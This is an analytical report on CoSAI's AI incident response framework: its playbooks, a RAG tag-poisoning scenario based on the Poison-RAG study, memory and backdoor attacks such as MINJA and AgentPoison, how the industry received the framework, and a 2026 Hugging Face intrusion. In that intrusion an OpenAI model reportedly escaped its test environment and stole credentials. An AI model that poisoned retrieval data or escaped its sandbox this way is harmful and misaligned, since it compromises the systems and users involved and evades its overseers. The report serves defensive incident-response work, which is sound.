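In its introductory post, CoSAI calls the playbooks "immediately usable by security operations teams". OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need some modification, and these six need a lot. Five rely on a "decision" step that the specification doesn't define, and their action steps contain no commands. The sixth, on training data, is closer to the standard but doesn't specify who executes its commands, and one command opens an analysis notebook that the framework doesn't include. It also ends once a person has reviewed the signs of poisoning, although CoSAI promises in the same post that every playbook will include containment and recovery. A security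 team can use the samples as flowcharts, but would have to rewrite them before any software could run them.

### Altered tags in a RAG system, from alert to recovery

One sample, Poison-RAG, deals with tags, the short labels attached to items in a database. Many RAG systems convert an item's text and tags into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the items whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Changing the tags can therefore move an item up or down in the results even if its title and main text stay the same.

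Suppose the bank's assistant finds help pages this way and outside contractors can edit the tags. Somebody changes the tags on the page about reporting fraud, and the assistant stops finding it. CoSAI's playbook would go as follows:

1. A detector examines new tags for meanings that don't fit the page and for their likely effect on how often the page appears.
2. If the tags look suspicious, the system removes the page from the search index. If not, the playbook ends.
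3. The team that looks after the tags receives an alert with the flagged tags and their scores.
4. A person approves, corrects or deletes each tag.
5. The system calculates new embeddings and rebuilds the index.
6. The team logs the incident and marks it for long-term monitoring.

The playbook comes from an experiment on film recommendations. *Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) used data on 365 users and 3,079 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The simulated attacker could see the recommendations but not how the system worked. It tried to push popular films down and obscure ones up by changing one, three or five tags per film.

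About 70% of the items had no tags, so Nazary and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model wrote descriptions of the films and software extracted tags from them. The table shows how often the final recommendations matched a film the user had chosen when the attacker picked tags for each film individually.

| Films | No attack | 1 tag | 3 tags | 5 tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, original tags | 27.1% | 25.5% | 25.0% | 24.0% |
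| Popular, AI-generated tags | 35.9% | 17.2% | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| Obscure, original tags | 7.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Obscure, AI-generated tags | 9.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The attacker managed to push popular films down but failed to push obscure ones up, and the obscure films even became less prominent. The attacker did worse when using one common pool of tags for all films. With the original tags, this made the popular films more prominent.

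Nazary and colleagues describe the AI-generated tags as a partial defense, mainly because films of middling popularity held up well. But their table shows that for popular films with AI-generated tags, a single altered tag cut the rate by more than half, while the drop with the original tags was small. (Their text attributes the small drop to the AI-generated tags instead.) The percentages fit a group of 192 test cases, in which hits would have fallen from 69 to 33 with the AI-generated tags and from 52 to 49 with the original ones. CoSAI warns in its summary of the study that adding tags automatically can amplify or mask an attack, and these figures support the warning.

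The experiment also showed a problem with the playbook's second step, which is to remove an item from the index. The attack that worked hides items, and removing the fraud page would hide it completely. Removal makes sense if the attacker wants people to see the item. Here, the bank should instead restore the last trusted version of the tags, so that customers can find the page while staff investigate.

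The playbook also leaves out some of CoSAI's own general advice. It has no steps for copying the index before changing it, testing afterwards whether the page has returned to its usual place, or finding out who changed the tags and what else that person edited. The detector may also miss the change, because the simulated attacker deliberately chose tags that suited the item.

It would also help the bank to check where the assistant's text comes from. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), a later study, tested changes to the text describing items and concluded that retrieval-augmented recommender systems need robust checks of this kind. The bank could also track how often the assistant retrieves each important page, as CoSAI recommends in its summary of the Poison-RAG study. A sudden drop in retrievals of the fraud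 page would be suspicious, however plausible the page's tags looked.

### Case studies from the laboratory

Poison-RAG is one of the framework's five case studies. Three others also come from research: a demonstration of prompt injection against ChatGPT; MINJA, an attack that plants false records in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation; and AgentPoison, which hides triggers in an agent's memory or lookup data. The fifth is a real crime, the 2019 theft of more than 106 million people's data from the bank Capital One. The attacker exploited a badly configured firewall and excessive cloud permissions, and no AI system was involved.

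CoSAI advertises "real-world case studies, including attacks on major financial institutions", but Capital One is the only such institution in the framework. The framework presents the Poison-RAG study under the heading "Real World Cases", along with scenarios about online shopping, video platforms and political news that the experiment did not test.

Research attacks are still useful to defenders because they show what to look for before criminals try it. According to CoSAI's summary, AgentPoison succeeded from start to finish in at least 63% of attempts while lowering accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than 1%. A company that tracked only average accuracy would probably miss the attack. But an experiment can't show how long a response team takes to find the cause, whether a supplier hands over its logs, or what it costs to keep a service offline. The theft of tokens from the chatbot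 company Drift, two months before the board approved the framework, would have been a better source for those lessons.

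## How the security industry has received the guidance

Most public comment on the workstream's guidance is about the incident framework, and much of the praise comes from CoSAI or people who work with it. A few independent practitioners also recommend the framework, but no organization appears to have publicly reported using it.

### Who recommends it

In its review of its second year, CoSAI calls its own papers "crucial guidance" and its report on agents "a landmark report". These descriptions are promotional and give a security chief little evidence of the papers' quality.

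The most favorable outside recommendation is in *AI Incident Response*, an online reading list for practitioners. Its compiler lists the framework first and calls it the "most operationally complete" document of its kind in 2026. But the compiler probably didn't try to run the playbooks, because he or she credits each one with following the CACAO format and covering containment, which none of them fully does. The compiler also copied the misprinted approval date.

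A walkthrough from March, RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), relies on CoSAI for much of its advice. RockCyber tells companies to keep their existing NIST-based procedure and add four things:

- logs of prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to memory;
- agreement in advance on who may restrict a model or shut it down;
- a rule that responders copy the evidence before they clear a model's memory;
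- rehearsals with the outside parties they would have to call, such as the platform's operator.

RockCyber took its response times from an OWASP project still at version 0.0.0, which allows one hour for a critical incident and a week for a minor one. RockCyber is not fully independent of CoSAI, because Rock Lambros, who publishes the RockCyber newsletter, appears as a CoSAI contributor in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the speaker list for a workshop on AI incidents. The security company UnderDefense (2026) also mentions CoSAI in a blog post, alongside MITRE ATLAS, as a source that extends ordinary incident playbooks.

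The workstream gets a fair amount of attention on GitHub, where CoSAI publishes its work. Users can star a project, which bookmarks it, or fork it, which gives them their own copy to edit. These were the counts on 26 July 2026:

| Workstream | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 54 | 10 |
| Defenders | 63 | 36 |
| Risk governance | 34 | 5 |
| Agents | 120 | 40 |

The defenders' workstream came second on both counts. People often fork a project to propose changes to it, so many of the 36 forks may belong to CoSAI's own contributors. The governance workstream is also more popular than its row suggests, because its Risk Map has a separate repository with 92 stars and 35 forks. These numbers don't include security chiefs who only download and read the finished paper.

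### New members of the steering committee

The best evidence of institutional support is that OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, have joined CoSAI's technical steering committee. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance publish their own security guidance and could have ignored CoSAI's. CoSAI sees their participation as recognition that its work is "at the forefront of this critical conversation".

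Membership in the committee doesn't oblige OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance to use its papers, however, and both still publish separately on the same subject. OWASP's incident guide for generative AI rates an incident on five kinds of impact and takes the highest score as its severity. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published *When the Playbook Breaks*, a guide by four Deloitte Italy consultants (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026). It covers logging, containment, forensics and recovery, much of the same ground as CoSAI's framework, and cites OWASP, MITRE and NIST but not CoSAI.

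### Citations and use

As of early December 2026, searches of the web and of research preprints turn up no official guidance or research paper that cites the incident framework, and no organization that says it has used it. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses it, because companies rarely publish their incident procedures and the framework is just thirteen months old.

The absence of CoSAI's framework from NIST's list matters more, because the US government, in its AI Action Plan, asked NIST to bring AI into the standards for incident response. At the workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon listed seven existing resources, including a guide from Japan but not the framework. They took their working definition of an attack on an AI system from a CISA playbook. NIST had heard of CoSAI, since Lambros was the first speaker listed for the session on such attacks.

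Experts also still see work to do on incident response. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third in their ranking of the most cost-effective work to do, about nine months after CoSAI published its own. Gekker and colleagues thank Phil Venables, who helped announce CoSAI for Google in 2024, so at least one person they consulted knew of the group. The experts may have wanted something broader than CoSAI's framework. Their priority includes coordination among all the organizations involved in an incident, which CoSAI mostly leaves to contracts.

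### Two government guides

The CISA playbook and the Japanese guide differ from CoSAI's framework in what they try to do.

| | CoSAI | CISA | Japan AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Main readers | Responders, engineers, security chiefs, compliance staff | AI providers, developers and adopters | Executives, responders, policymakers, small companies |
| Scope | Handling security incidents in AI systems | Sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities | AI behavior that goes beyond the risk people will accept |
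| What it adds | Sample playbooks and lists of evidence | An account of what CISA may do with a report | A way to judge how well a company can observe and control its AI |

CISA developed its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook with about 150 specialists, who worked through two simulated incidents at exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. CoSAI's rules don't require such exercises. The playbook explains how to share information voluntarily with the agency and its partners, so it begins roughly where CoSAI's advice on reporting ends. RockCyber points out that the playbook excludes risks to life, health, property and the environment. A hospital with a compromised diagnostic model could use it to report the attack, but would have to handle the danger to patients through its own safety procedures.

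The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) starts from the premise that AI incidents are inevitable. The institute asks how far a company can see what its AI system is doing (observability) and limit the damage (controllability). Suppose the bank's assistant starts giving wrong answers because of one corrupted help page. Staff who can disconnect sources but can't see which page the assistant used may have to switch off the whole assistant. If they can see the page but can't remove it, they can't stop the wrong answers. A bank could use this test before an incident to find out which of its systems would be hardest to manage.

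The institute leaves detailed procedures for later publications. CoSAI's framework is the most useful of the three for a team responding to an attack, even though its playbooks need rewriting.

### Another alliance, and another place to report

In 2025 CoSAI called for fewer competing frameworks, but the number of organizations in the field has kept growing. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, promises in *AI security has to be built in the open* to provide open models and tools that defenders can inspect and run on their own machines. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, emphasizes the roles of Nvidia and Cisco, both also members of CoSAI.

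Most of the alliance's plans don't duplicate CoSAI's work, because the alliance wants to build software and CoSAI mainly writes guidance. They overlap more in incident reporting. The alliance has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn the affected parties and turn recurring failures into recommended controls. Companies can already report to CISA, to MITRE ATLAS or to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures. If each collects only some of the reports, none will have complete information about which attacks are spreading.

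The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, so they evidently don't think the existing channels are enough. SAFE is still a proposal open for comment, and Nvidia and Cisco are well placed to ask that it use CoSAI's incident categories. Companies could then write one report and send it to several places.

### The objection that vendors wrote it

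The workstream's leads work for Cisco and Trend Micro, which sell the kind of products that the investment paper says companies urgently need, so a skeptical reader could take the paper for marketing.

Srinivasan and Rao (2026), who chair CoSAI's steering committee, write that technical participation is free, that everything the group produces is on GitHub, and that its more than 45 partner organizations include rivals such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They argue that the group's discussions matter because vendors rarely agree on AI security.

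Competition among the companies makes it hard for one of them to add advice to the guidance that only its own products satisfy. It protects less against a bias they share, and every security vendor gains when customers spend more on AI security. Outsiders can comment on a draft, but the sponsors control the board that approves it.

Some of the advice is also inconvenient for vendors. Srinivasan and Rao tell customers to demand records of what AI coding tools read, wrote and had permission to do. They want customers to ask security companies whether their products can learn an agent's normal behavior as well as a person's, a question Cisco and Trend Micro would have to answer themselves. Companies can do much of the work in the incident framework, such as keeping logs and practicing recovery, with their own staff.

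Gekker and colleagues dealt with a similar conflict of interest more openly. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and standards for top-tier testing came second in the cost-effectiveness ranking. They state in the paper which recommendations could bring Irregular more business. RAND, the research organization that ran the review, gave this statement to independent reviewers and asked them to look for signs of influence. CoSAI's approval steps include no comparable outside review, and adding one would answer the objection better than the number of partners does.

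### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of the internal network of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread over a weekend. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark, and no human directed the attack. Fortune (2026) reported, however, that OpenAI said a combination of models was involved.

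The responders wanted AI agents to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that they first tried leading commercial models over the internet, and that this failed. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

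The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. An analysis that would usually have taken days took hours, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company.

CoSAI's framework would have helped with other parts of the response, such as replacing the stolen credentials. But the preparation list in its executive summary covers an inventory of models, roles, playbooks and training, and doesn't mention the AI tools that responders themselves will need. The table of contents has no heading for these tools either.

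The framework tells investigators to isolate any AI tools they use, but a team that does this could still discover during an attack that the tools refuse to do the work.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. It adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, made a similar recommendation in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Meghnagi and colleagues also want companies to decide ahead of time how they will select such models and limit their use.

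A bank should be able to afford this, but it is less clear whether a small company could. One reader commented on Hugging Face's post to ask whether a firm without expensive servers could analyze an attack like this, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2.

The quarterly exercise that CoSAI recommends could reveal the problem in time, but only if staff do more than talk through an imagined attack. They would have to give their model a realistic attack log and check whether the model will read it.
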